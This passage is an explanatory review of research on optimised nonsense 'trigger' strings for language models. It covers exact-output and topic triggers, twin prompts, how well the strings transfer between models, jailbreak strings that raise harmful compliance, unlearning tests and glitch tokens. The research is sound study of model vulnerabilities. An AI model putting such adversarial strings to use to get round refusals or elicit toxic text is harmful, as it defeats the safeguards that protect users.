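Cherepanova and Zou also used a looser measure of success. They converted each output and its target into vectors with a sentence-embedding model, which gives similar sentences similar vectors. They counted an output as a success if the cosine of the angle between the two vectors was above 0.9, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. On the Wikipedia sentences, this raised the success rate from 66% to 80% for Vicuna-7B and from 40% to 51% for Llama 2 7B. On headlines, the rate for Llama 2 13B rose only from 13% to 14%.

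Exact match therefore understates how often the strings control the subject. The size of the gap is unknown, because even a threshold of 0.9 counts only outputs that nearly repeat the target sentence. Most outputs either matched the target exactly on this measure or scored below 0.7, and the low-scoring outputs could include both texts about the right subject and texts about something else, such as cleaning services. To separate them, someone would have to read each output and mark it as on-topic or off-topic, as Heidenreich and Williams did for GPT-2.

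### Does nonsense work better than an ordinary instruction?

Cherepanova and Zou also compared their strings with ordinary prompts, which consisted of "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target. They calculated how improbable the target was after each kind of prompt. For Llama 2 7B and the Wikipedia sentences, *Talking Nonsense* lists a "perplexity" of 0.60 after the nonsense strings and 1.9 after the ordinary prompts.

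These figures are easy to misread. A perplexity cannot be lower than 1, which is its value when the model is certain of every token. The formula in the paper is for the logarithm of the perplexity, so the figures must be average negative log-probabilities. They convert as follows:

after nonsense: perplexity = e^0.60 ≈ 1.8, probability per token = e^−0.60 ≈ 0.55

after "Repeat this sentence": perplexity = e^1.9 ≈ 6.7, probability per token = e^−1.9 ≈ 0.15

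The per-token probabilities are geometric averages, so a 15-token sentence averaging 0.55 per token has a probability of about 1 in 8,000. Such strings are therefore reliable only under greedy decoding.

For Vicuna-7B, the corresponding figures are 0.26 after nonsense and 0.09 after the ordinary prompt, or probabilities of about 0.77 and 0.91 per token. The nonsense strings therefore did better than the ordinary prompt on Llama 2 but worse on Vicuna.

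The result for Llama 2 is weak evidence that nonsense works better than English. Each nonsense string came from a search of 1,000 rounds, whereas the English prompt was a single fixed phrase that nobody had tuned. Llama 2 may also have tended to begin with a short remark such as "Sure" before repeating the sentence. Such a reply would follow the instruction but score badly, because the formula treats the target as the start of the output. A fairer test would search for good English instructions too.

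### A model trained to forget Harry Potter

Cherepanova and Zou tried their method on a version of Llama 2 7B that Eldan and Russinovich had trained in 2023 to forget the Harry Potter books. They used 60 target texts about the books, such as "Nagini is the name of Voldemort's beloved snake". The method found working strings for 66% of these texts on the original Llama 2 and for 36% on the retrained model.

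The average "perplexity" of the target texts was 3.19 for the original model and 4.28 for the retrained one. If these are logarithms too, as seems likely, the average probability per token fell from about 4% to 1.4%. The retraining made text about Harry Potter less probable and harder for the search to produce. This fits the idea that improbable targets are harder to reach, but *Talking Nonsense* reports no test of the retrained model on other subjects. Some of the added difficulty could be because the retraining made the model harder to steer in general.

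This also doesn't show that the retrained model still remembered a third of the facts, because some of the target texts are false. One describes Hermione's cat as white and named Snowy, but in the books the cat is ginger and named Crookshanks. Another describes Harry's wand as oak, when it is holly. A model that prints a false statement about the books did not recall it from them. The search used the target's exact wording to choose its string, so the string itself may supply much of the information.

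### Do the strings work on other models?

Early tests suggested that topic triggers transfer between models. Wallace and colleagues gave their GPT-2 trigger to the next larger GPT-2, which has 345 million parameters, and that model produced racist text in 58% of samples. In 2023, Subhash and colleagues found that the same string also worked on OPT-350M, an open model from Meta. Wallace and colleagues listed transfer between models as one of the defining features of such triggers. But the models tested are similar in size and design, and both tests used the same string.

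Transfer between models seems much weaker when the test requires exact wording. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) describes a small test with 100 three-token prompts, each of which made GPT-2 produce a particular two-token toxic comment. A version of GPT-3 gave the identical comment for 4% of these prompts and the same first token for 50%, and about 21% of its outputs were toxic. As with the *Moskva* album, a string can fail to reproduce the exact wording on another model but still produce output of the same general character.

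AutoPrompt's search finds prompts that make a model answer questions or classify text, and these prompts lose more of their effect as the difference between models grows. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) reports that they generally worked best on the model used in the search. They held up fairly well between two sizes of BERT and less well between different types of model. *Explaining Patterns in Data with Language Models via Interpretable Autoprompting* (2022) describes a similar test with prompts found using GPT-J (6 billion parameters). On the much larger GPT-3, AutoPrompt's strings did only slightly better than no prompt at all. Readable prompts from another search method transferred better, and their advantage was greater on the larger models.

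Readable words also seem to help nonsense strings transfer. Rakotonirina and colleagues mention that, in a 2023 study also led by Rakotonirina, the machine-made prompts that transferred best contained a larger share of English words. This matters for the most impressive transfer figures, which come from twin prompts.

Melamed and colleagues took 100 twin prompts that they had found on Vicuna-7B and gave them to 14 models. GPT-4 then judged whether each response answered the original, readable prompt, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 3 (faithfully). These are some of the results:

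| Model | Responses with the top score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75 |
| Vicuna-7B (the source of the strings) | 71 |
| Mistral Small | 67 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 64 |
| GPT-4 | 62 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 |

All the models except Claude 3 Haiku received the top score for more than half of the strings. Gemini Pro did better than Vicuna, even though the search had optimised the strings for Vicuna. If the strings worked by exploiting peculiarities of Vicuna, we would expect Vicuna to have a clear lead.

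A simpler explanation is that capable models can often read the strings. The searches started from GPT-4's readable guesses at the original prompts, and many relevant words remained in the results. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil." was "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". A person could guess at the request from "aerate soil" and "ways", and *két* is Hungarian for "two". Melamed and colleagues did not test the remaining English words on their own, so it is unclear how much the rest of each string contributed on the other models. Their figures are good evidence that models from 2023 and 2024 could answer badly garbled questions, but weaker evidence about strings with no readable clue. The same caution applies to the scrambled sentences that Duan and colleagues used to test question answering across models.

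Melamed and colleagues also measured transfer between models in the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. Twins from the larger models worked very well on the smaller ones, but transfer from smaller to larger models was weaker. This makes it harder to find strings on a small open model and use them on a leading one.

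### Models trained on people's preferences

The most systematic study of transfer, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), also gave the most negative results. The researchers tested strings meant to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and measured how much each string raised the rate of harmful responses across 13 open models. Six of these models had gone through preference optimisation, in which developers train a model on judgements about which of several responses is better. The others had learned mainly by imitating example responses.

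Strings from Vicuna and Guanaco models, which belong to the imitation group, transferred to some but not all of the other models in that group, and had little or no effect on the preference-trained models. On the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, the average increase was zero. Strings also failed to transfer in either direction between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, although the two models are closely related. Among commercial models, Meade and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding of transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put little weight on either result because the companies may have patched their models against known strings.

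Preference training does not protect a model against all trigger strings. Cherepanova and Zou found strings that made the Llama 2 models in this study produce 42% to 55% of their toxic sentences. Their task was easier, because they needed only one string per sentence and counted a success as soon as the sentence appeared. Meade and colleagues needed one string that worked with 25 different requests, and a separate model had to judge the responses harmful. Even when Meade and colleagues searched on the larger Llama 2 directly, the strings raised the rate of harmful responses by only 4 percentage points on average.

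Meade and colleagues also studied strings meant to produce outputs that the model was trained to avoid. Models are not trained to avoid harmless topics such as the shape of the earth or Hennepin Avenue, so a string for one of these topics has less to overcome. They did not test whether triggers for harmless topics transfer better to preference-trained models.

### What researchers have found since 2024

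*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to the topic experiments. It looks for prompts that don't mention the task but change how a model answers test questions. Most of these prompts are readable English about a persona, a ritual or a style of speech. A language model writes candidates, a filter rejects any that contain words related to the task, and the model then writes variations on the five that work best. The search needs no gradients. The target models had between 0.8 billion and 27 billion parameters.

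The readable prompts, which were supposedly unrelated to the goal, sometimes worked better than a direct instruction. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, chose option A 92% of the time when told always to pick the first answer and 99.7% of the time with the readable prompts. However, the search for these prompts favoured themes of being first, so they were not entirely unrelated to the goal. They did much worse when the aim was to make the same model answer arithmetic questions with a prime number, succeeding 15% of the time compared with 66% for the direct instruction.

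Batorski and colleagues also tried prompts made mostly of meaningless digits, punctuation and clusters of consonants, with just enough English to specify the answer format. With these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B answered 55% of GPQA questions correctly, compared with 54% with the readable unrelated prompts and 41% with the best of several standard prompts. But the gibberish made it choose option A only 57% of the time.

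Gibberish can steer a model to a very specific output, so Batorski and colleagues go too far in concluding that this strictly requires coherent language. On the smallest model, gibberish led to option A 63% of the time, compared with 51% for the direct command. Cherepanova and Zou had also obtained whole sentences from gibberish. The search method probably explains much of the difference between the two groups' results. The main search by Batorski and colleagues tests about 100 candidates. If their gibberish search was similar, it tested far fewer than the 256,000 that GCG tested for each of Cherepanova and Zou's strings.

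The unrelated prompts transferred poorly between models. For instance, OLMo-3-7B scored 90% on a set of school mathematics problems with a prompt that Batorski and colleagues had found on that model. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 38% with the same prompt and 53% with one found on Qwen itself.

Other recent studies have different aims. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, looked for short fixed insertions that make models worse at ordinary tasks. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found some insertions that lowered scores by 40 percentage points on average. Strings from the 2019 search method had almost no effect on the same models' scores. Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, found that nonsense alone could elicit harmful text from four open models of about 7 billion parameters, but that this was harder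 than with readable instructions present.

Nobody appears to have published a test of topic triggers on a current frontier model. The direct measurements of topic control still come from GPT-2, and the largest model in these recent studies has 27 billion parameters. The closest evidence for the leading commercial systems is Melamed and colleagues' test of twin prompts on GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 3, which newer models have since replaced. Outside researchers can't access these systems' parameters, so they have to use strings from smaller models, which have often transferred badly, or search using only the model's outputs, as Batorski and colleagues did.

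## Which parts of the string do the work?

A few recognisable words and the last token account for much of a trigger string's effect. The other tokens are harder to explain, because many look like padding, yet changing just one usually stops the string from producing its exact target sentence.

### The Hennepin Avenue string, piece by piece

This is the whole string that Cherepanova and Zou found in 2024 for making Llama 2 7B print "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota, United States.":

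`:::wiki henrainenska oktober!!! what Road in}}{\) Minnesota edit{{ Unity Jiri:[texte`

Several pieces have a visible connection with the target:

| Piece | Possible connection |
|---|---|
| "in", "Minnesota" | Both occur in the target |
| "hen" | The first three letters of "Hennepin" |
| "Road" | Close in meaning to "Avenue" and "street" |
| "Unity" | Resembles "United" |
| "wiki", "edit", "{{" | The target comes from Wikipedia, where editors use double braces in the code of a page |
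| "!!!" | Possibly left over from the exclamation marks with which the search started |
| "rainenska", "oktober", "what", "Jiri", "texte", the other symbols | None that is obvious |

Some of these connections may be coincidences, since it is easy to find hints of an answer you already know. But strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki", "ipedia" or "Wikipedia", although none of the target sentences did, and strings for news headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". Llama 2 and Vicuna were probably trained on a lot of text from Wikipedia and news sites, so these words may make the opening of an encyclopedia article or a headline more probable.

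Only "in" and "Minnesota" match the target exactly, which is typical. On the two 7-billion-parameter models, about 2 of a string's 20 tokens, on average, also occurred in its target. Strings with more matches were not clearly more successful. The correlation was 0.06, with a p-value of 0.09, so chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about 9% of the time. Even if the correlation is real, it accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in success.

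Keywords may still be important, because a count of exact matches ignores words like "Road" and "wiki". But they are not always enough. The failed string for the sentence about Eric and his oppressive mortgage contains "officially", "Eric now" and "with an opp", yet Vicuna responded with text about cleaning services.

What the models wrote after the target is better evidence that they use the contents of the strings. One string for a headline about Manchester Airport contained the words "Liverpool Gazette", which are not in the headline. Llama 2 printed the headline and then a news report that cited the Liverpool Gazette. A string for a sentence about a genus of worms contained the fragment "Steophib". Vicuna printed the sentence and added that people commonly call these worms "stophibian", apparently treating a meaningless fragment as information about the subject. The brackets and dollar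 signs can also affect the output. After one string, Llama 2 completed a sentence from an email and then said that the user's code was a bit difficult to understand.

### Do the strings have any structure?

For Llama 2 7B, *Talking Nonsense* also lists an average "perplexity" of 11.73 for the trigger strings, 11.56 for strings of random tokens and 4.10 for ordinary prompts. If these are logarithms, like the paper's other perplexity figures, the actual values are about 124,000, 105,000 and 60. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens equal probability would have a perplexity of 32,000, so Llama 2 would then be giving the tokens of a trigger string less probability than choosing tokens at random would. By this measure, the trigger strings are no more natural than random ones.

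Conditional entropy gives a slightly different result. It measures how uncertain the next token is for someone who knows only the token before it:

H(Y | X) = −( the sum of p(x, y) × log( p(x, y) / p(x) ) ), over all pairs of neighbouring tokens x, y

Cherepanova and Zou pooled the strings and calculated a value of 13.08 for trigger strings, 13.35 for random strings and 12.06 for ordinary prompts. This puts the trigger strings about a fifth of the way from random strings to ordinary prompts. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the trigger strings have some order.

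The ranking is more trustworthy than the values. If a token occurs n times, simple counts cannot give more than log₂ n bits of uncertainty about what follows it, so an average of 13 bits would require tokens that occur about 8,000 times each, but the 800 strings for one model contain only about 16,000 tokens in total. The published figures may include a correction for small samples, or they may be the entropy of pairs of tokens. In either case, the entropy would also fall if the searches kept choosing the same tokens, such as "wiki", in no particular order.

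### Measuring the influence of each token

To find out which tokens matter, researchers have to change them and see what happens. Melamed and colleagues did this on a large scale in 2025. They searched for twin prompts on 17 open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 families, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model except Pythia came in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

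They took 1,200 ordinary prompts from four collections and ran up to 500 rounds of GCG for each. They then discarded every twin with a KL divergence above 10, so their findings apply only to successful searches. Between 532 and 1,156 twins remained for each model.

Fragments such as "auored" make most twins hard to interpret, so the researchers also trained a small model whose tokens are whole words and punctuation marks. It has six layers and a vocabulary of 46,137 tokens. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories simple enough for a three-year-old. The search produced 2,043 good twins for this model from 5,000 prompts.

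They measured the influence of a token by deleting it and calculating how far the model's output distribution moved:

influence of token i = KL( p ‖ p without token i )

The story model's twin for "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." starts with "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat" and ends with "glanced dancers." These are the highest scores for this pair and for a pair from Pythia-1.4B:

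| Prompt | Most influential tokens |
|---|---|
| "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." | full stop (14.80), "Tom" (7.65), "played" (2.13) |
| Its twin | full stop (16.23), "Bee" (2.75), "dancers" (0.74) |
| "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website." | full stop (4.00), "Construct" (2.04), "book" (1.74) |
| Its twin | "?)." (3.68), "URL" (2.65), ":**" (0.77) |

Deleting the full stop from the twin about Tom makes a typical continuation about 11 million times less probable, while deleting "Bee" makes it about 16 times less probable. Both figures assume natural logarithms. Across the whole study, the most influential token had a far larger effect than the others, and the least influential had almost none.

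Punctuation was the most common kind of token in first place, at least for the base models. Nouns were the most common in the other places and overall. Melamed and colleagues sorted the tokens with part-of-speech software, whose labels for fragments like "auored" are guesses. The story model does not have this problem, because its tokens are real words.

The high scores for punctuation probably reflect grammar more than topic. Without the full stop, the story model has to continue the old sentence instead of beginning a new one, so it becomes very unlikely to start the same way. A change to the first word of the output can produce a huge KL divergence even if the story is still about Tom. Melamed and colleagues note that the punctuation usually comes at the end of the prompt, and they link its influence to the special position of the last token.

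Language models may also gather information at punctuation marks. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested this by having GPT-2 answer questions about a text while the researchers set the hidden states of chosen tokens to zero, one layer at a time. In layers 7 to 11, GPT-2 still performed well when they zeroed nearly all tokens but spared the full stops and question marks. Its performance collapsed when they zeroed only those marks, so GPT-2 had apparently gathered the information it needed there. The pattern was much weaker in a DeepSeek model and in Gemma, so it may not explain the effect of punctuation on other models.

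Deleting one token at a time also misses tokens that have the same effect as each other. Pythia's twin for "At around 10:30 a.m.," contains the word "approached" twice in a row. Deleting one copy leaves the other in place, so both could receive low scores even if the string needs one of them to work.

Ordinary prompts depended on punctuation and nouns just as their gibberish twins did, and one token again had most of the influence. Dependence on a few tokens is therefore not specific to gibberish.

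### Are rare tokens important?

Melamed and colleagues had access to the training text of two models, Pythia-1.4B and the story model. For both, the twins did use rarer tokens than the original prompts.

In ordinary text, a few words such as "the" occur very often and most words occur rarely. Token frequencies were much more even in the twins than in the original prompts. The researchers measured this with normalised entropy, the entropy of the token frequencies divided by its maximum possible value. A score of 1 means all tokens occur equally often. For the story model, the twins scored 0.90 and the original prompts 0.71. For Pythia, the twins scored 0.93 and the original prompts 0.80.

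Melamed and colleagues suggest that rare tokens may give a stronger signal during the search because models have had less training on them. They cite glitch tokens as evidence that models can be sensitive to tokens that rarely appeared in their training data. A simpler possibility is that the strings contain many rare tokens because most of the vocabulary is rare and the loss does not favour common words. Comparing the twins with ordinary prompts cannot separate these explanations, so comparing them with random strings would be more informative.

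The earlier twins for Vicuna-7B worked about as well without foreign and unusual symbols, which also suggests that rare tokens don't play a large role.

### Idle tokens, fillers and keywords

Rakotonirina and colleagues give the most detailed account of what individual tokens do in fixed-text triggers. They tested six Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. Their main results come from 208 ten-token strings for Pythia-6.9B.

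They first removed as many tokens as possible. At each step, they tried deleting each token in turn and kept a shorter string if it still produced the same continuation word for word. The string that made Pythia call a film "a mess" still worked without "proper", "SP", "184", "Mat" and the unprintable character. Only "pulls", "Ryan", "critics", "embry" and the quotation mark remained.

On Pythia-6.9B, 73% of the strings could lose at least one token, and about 20% of all tokens were unnecessary. The search probably left them there because it had to fill exactly ten places. Digits, punctuation, code and other non-linguistic tokens made up 47% of the tokens the researchers removed, but only 24% of those they kept.

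The share of idle tokens was about 29% for Pythia-12B but only 4% for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only model in the study with instruction training. If other chat models resemble OLMo-7B-Instruct, idle tokens explain little of the gibberish in their strings.

Rakotonirina and colleagues then replaced each token in the shortened strings, one at a time, with each of 10,000 common tokens. About three-quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The median number of substitutes was 15, but some tokens had hundreds, which raised the average to 303.

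Tokens with few substitutes tend to be keywords, and their substitutes are often related in meaning. "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran". The researchers call tokens with many substitutes "fillers". Digits, word fragments and parts of names can often replace them, and these substitutes have no meaning in common.

Replacing a single keyword can change what a model writes. One string contained "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides", and Pythia continued it with "to sell it to pay off her debts." When the researchers replaced "Anne" with "Im", the painting went to a wealthy collector instead. When they replaced "creditors" with a pair of brackets, the model wrote about taking a break from work and going for a walk. "Creditors" evidently contributed the debts, as a reader would expect.

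The role of fillers is harder to explain. Rakotonirina and colleagues had already removed every token whose deletion did no harm, so each remaining filler is needed, even though replacing it with another token has little effect. One possible reason is that deleting a token makes its neighbors adjacent and changes the distances between other tokens, while replacing it keeps the spacing the same. The experiments do not test this explanation directly.

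Most tokens are not freely replaceable. On average, a token had 303 substitutes, only 3% of the tokens that the researchers tried. Among the word-like tokens, 34% had more than 50 substitutes, compared with 55% of the non-linguistic ones.

People can recognise many of the important tokens. The four researchers looked at the strings and their continuations and marked the tokens that seemed important. The marked tokens had a median of 2 substitutes. For the unmarked tokens, the paper gives a median of 15 in the text and 35 in a table. The table is probably right, since 15 is also the median for all tokens together. But the researchers had already seen the continuations, so the result does not show that a person could predict the output from the string.

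Sometimes a replacement changed the continuation in a sensible way. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". To see how common this is, Rakotonirina and colleagues looked at the roughly 3% of replacements that changed exactly one word of the continuation. The new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old word in 59% of these cases, compared with 48% for the original token. The tendency is real but weak, and most cases are less clear than the Phoenix example.

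### The last token

The last token of a string is the hardest to delete or replace without weakening the string's effect. One string contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ends with "they". Pythia continues it with "attack the body's own tissues." The medical words set the topic, and "they" makes a verb such as "attack" grammatical as the next word.

Rakotonirina and colleagues checked how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on. Most pairs inside the strings never occur in the Pile, but the pair formed by the last token of the string and the first token of the continuation is about as common as a pair in natural text.

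The researchers repeated their tests on the ordinary Wikipedia passages they had started from. The passages averaged about 39 tokens, and the researchers could remove 61% of them without changing the continuation. Again, the last token was the most important, and the rest included both keywords and fillers. After pruning, some passages looked like telegrams or unstructured lists, similar to the strings the search had produced.

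### How easily do the strings break?

Cherepanova and Zou changed randomly chosen tokens in strings that worked on Llama 2 and Vicuna. According to the main text of their paper, removing or replacing a single token made over 70% of the strings fail. The introduction gives a different figure for removal, with fewer than 20% of the strings still working, which implies that over 80% failed. Changing two or more tokens made over 90% fail. Reordering did slightly less damage, but over 95% still failed when at least four tokens changed places.

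These results are compatible with the finding that most of Pythia's strings still work without one of their tokens, because Cherepanova and Zou removed tokens at random, while Rakotonirina and colleagues looked for tokens that could be removed without breaking the string. If about one token in five is unnecessary, removing a random token should break a string about 80% of the time. This is close to what happened on Llama 2 and Vicuna, although the two studies used different strings and models.

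Removing all the punctuation broke 97% of the strings for Llama 2. That is not much higher than we would expect if punctuation had no special role, because most of these strings contain several punctuation marks, and removing any two tokens already breaks over 90% of strings. The Hennepin Avenue string, for example, would lose its colons, exclamation marks and brackets.

The order of the tokens before the last one also matters, so they don't act only as a set of keywords. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the Pythia strings and compared the new continuations with the old ones using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that is 1 for identical texts. The average score was 0.03 when they shuffled everything and 0.06 when they kept the last token in place. Shuffling the shortened Wikipedia passages changed the continuations about as much, with scores of 0.02 and 0.03.

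Part of the explanation may be that some neighbouring tokens commonly occur together in that order. Among pairs from the strings that occur in the Pile in either order, 60.5% were in the more common order. Random ordering would give about 50%, so the strings have some natural local order, but not much. Shuffling can also separate tokens that make up a single word.

In a 2023 study, Melamed and colleagues compared twins with their original prompts. The twins were unusually sensitive to reordering in only some model families, but replacing tokens hurt them more than the originals in every family. Melamed and colleagues replaced each token with the same placeholder for an unknown word, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of real tokens and found some that did no harm. The placeholder is a severe test because it may disrupt a prompt even when it replaces a filler token that many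 ordinary tokens could replace harmlessly.

### Topic triggers may be less fragile

Nearly all these tests measure changes in exact wording, so a shuffled string that produced a different sentence about the same film would get a very low BLEU score. For topic triggers, the best evidence on individual words comes from Subhash and colleagues, who in 2023 analyzed the string that Wallace and colleagues had found to trigger racist text. Of its four words, only the last, which names a racial group, has a clear meaning.

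Researchers deleted words from the left of the string and generated ten sentences with each shorter version. Offensive text became less common with each deletion, and the last word alone did not have the effect, so the three opaque words contributed to it.

They also tried all 24 orders of the four words. The string produced coherent racist text in 5 of the 6 orders that kept the original last word last, but in only 1 of the other 18. The order of the other three words seems to have mattered little, although reordering the words can also change how the model divides the string into tokens.

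When the researchers replaced the last word with the name of another group or nationality, the model wrote offensive text about that group. When they used random English words instead, only 5 of 100 led to problematic text. Words from the offensive sentences used in the search had no consistent effect. So the last word determined whom the text was about, and the other words seem to have influenced its tone.

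Subhash and colleagues warn that this analysis covers only one string, but it is still a reason not to assume that topic triggers are as fragile as strings that make a model produce exact sentences.

### How much do recognisable words explain?

A 2025 experiment by Duan and colleagues comes closest to measuring this. They tested how well models could answer questions about three texts: an ordinary sentence, the shuffled words and exclamation marks they used as the starting point in their search for a scrambled version, and the final optimised string. One set of questions was about invented facts that the models could not have learned in training, and the other was simple arithmetic. The table gives the share of correct answers for models that the researchers had not used in the search.

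| Questions and model | Original text | Shuffled words | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, average of five models | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Invented facts, GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% |
| Arithmetic, average of five models | 88% | 27% | 54% |
| Arithmetic, GPT-4o | 95% | 25% | 53% |

On average, the shuffled words alone preserved 55% of the original accuracy on invented facts and 31% on arithmetic, compared with about 82% and 61% for the optimised strings. Keywords therefore explain a large part of the effect, especially when the answer is a single fact. But the models answered more questions correctly with the optimised strings, even though those strings look worse to a person than the shuffled words do.

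Duan and colleagues argue that models filter out the irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest. This could explain why the irrelevant tokens do little harm, but not why the optimised strings work better than the same words among exclamation marks. The search may have restored some useful word order. The original sentence "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week." became a string in which "The", "stock" and "price" are again in the right order, with fragments between them. The search also added "got" and the German word *durch* ("through" or "by"), which may carry some of the lost grammar.

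These percentages apply to scrambled sentences, which started with all the right words, and no comparable figure exists for strings that started from exclamation marks. One or two relevant words and a suitable ending may be most of what a topic trigger needs, though the evidence is thin. They are clearly not enough to produce an exact sentence. "Road", "Minnesota" and "wiki" suggest a Wikipedia article about a street in Minnesota, but not Hennepin Avenue in particular. The fragment "hen" may help, but the tests do not show what "oktober" or "Jiri" adds, or whether Llama 2 needs them.

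## Which nonsense strings work without a search?

Some nonsense strings strongly affect a model even though nobody optimised them. The effect comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, or from what the training data did and did not contain. Researchers found the best-known examples, glitch tokens, while looking for something else.

### The discovery of glitch tokens

In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins were developing a search for prompts that would make a GPT model produce a chosen word. Their method moved embeddings by gradient descent while keeping them close to real tokens, so the arrangement of the real tokens mattered. They sorted the vocabulary's embeddings into clusters and looked up the token closest to each cluster's centre.

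They expected these tokens to be related to the rest of the cluster. Instead, the same few odd tokens kept appearing, such as "TheNitromeFan", "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", and most of them did not belong to the cluster. Many were close to the centre of the whole set.

This position explains the odd result. The clustering method assigns each token to only one cluster, but a token in the middle of the whole set can be the closest token to the centres of many clusters. A cluster's own members can be far from its centre because small differences add up over hundreds of coordinates. A token that differs from the centre by 0.1 in each of 768 coordinates is 0.1 × √768, or about 2.8, away from it.

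Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in its vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, which they gave to ChatGPT in lists of 50. That left 374 problem tokens. They classed 241 of these as merely confusing. For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty", both sensible guesses for fragments that rarely stand alone.

The other 133 were stranger. ChatGPT repeated "TheNitromeFan" as "182". When asked to repeat "guiActiveUn", GPT-3 replied "You are not a robot" about as often as "You are a banana", even under greedy decoding. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several replies had almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors determined which one GPT-3 gave.

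### Where the names came from

The follow-up post *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traced several of the names to r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards together, one number per post. "Smartstocks" and "Adinida" were prolific counters, and "davidjl" is short for the username davidjl123. According to the software developer Simon Willison, davidjl123 topped the forum's ranking with 163,477 posts. Willison also recorded GPT-4 misreading "davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

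Other glitch tokens are by-products of the way byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* notes that "TheNitrome" is token 42,089 and "TheNitromeFan" is token 42,090. Tokens are numbered in the order they were merged, so the tokenizer created the shorter token as a step towards the longer one and then kept both. Whenever the full username appears, the tokenizer uses the longer token. The model therefore receives "TheNitrome" only when something other than "Fan" follows it, which hardly ever happens.

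### How a token can miss its training

Developers usually build the tokenizer first, from one collection of text, and then train the model on another. If the first collection includes pages full of r/counting usernames and the second does not, the names become tokens the model is never trained on. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested this as a partial explanation, and later counts support it. *Glitch Token Catalog* lists the GPT-2 tokens rarest in OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training text. Most of those its author tested behaved as glitch tokens.

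The training rule shows what happens to such a token's embedding, e. The loss depends on e only when the token occurs in the input, so for a token that never occurs the gradient is zero. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step. With a learning rate η and a decay rate λ, the update is:

e ← e − η × (gradient + λe), which becomes e ← (1 − ηλ) × e when the gradient is zero

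If η stayed at 0.0003 and λ at 0.1, the embedding would shrink to about 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, the embedding would keep its random starting value. In both cases, the model's layers receive a vector with no information about how people use the token.

The model also has an output vector u for each token, and the token's score is u · h, where h is the last hidden state. The gradient of the loss with respect to u is:

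(p − y) × h

Here p is the probability the model gives the token, and y is 1 if the token is the correct next one and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, y is always 0, so every step moves u slightly in the direction opposite to h. The output vectors of all unused tokens therefore drift in a similar direction, and their scores become very low. This helps explain why a model often cannot repeat a glitch token even right after receiving it.

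GPT-2 represents each token with the same vector in input and output, while GPT-J uses separate ones. In GPT-2, training therefore shapes an unused token's vector only to keep the model from outputting that token, and the model uses this same vector when it reads the token. This may be why Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens near the centre of GPT-J's embeddings but unusually far from the centre in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2.

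### Finding under-trained tokens automatically

In 2024, Land and Bartolo turned both effects into a detection method. For models with separate input vectors, they rank tokens by the length of those vectors and treat the shortest as suspects. For models with shared vectors, they start from tokens that are known to be unused, such as placeholders that developers reserved for later. They average the vectors of these tokens to get a reference vector r, and calculate how far each token's vector u points away from it:

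distance = 1 − (u · r) / (length of u × length of r)

They then check the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with prompts that repeat a token so often that the model should predict it again. If the token's probability stays below 1% in all these prompts, they count it as under-trained. To see how many such tokens they miss by checking only 2%, they also ran the check on nearly the whole vocabulary of OLMo v1.7, an open 7-billion-parameter model. This confirmed 191 under-trained tokens, of which the top 2% had included 175, or about 92%.

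These are some of their counts:

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 14 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 |

GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has about three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2. GPT-NeoX has a vocabulary of almost the same size but only 10 under-trained tokens. Its developers built the tokenizer and trained the model on the same collection, the Pile. This contrast is good evidence that glitch tokens come mainly from a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model, although large vocabularies also tend to contain more of them.

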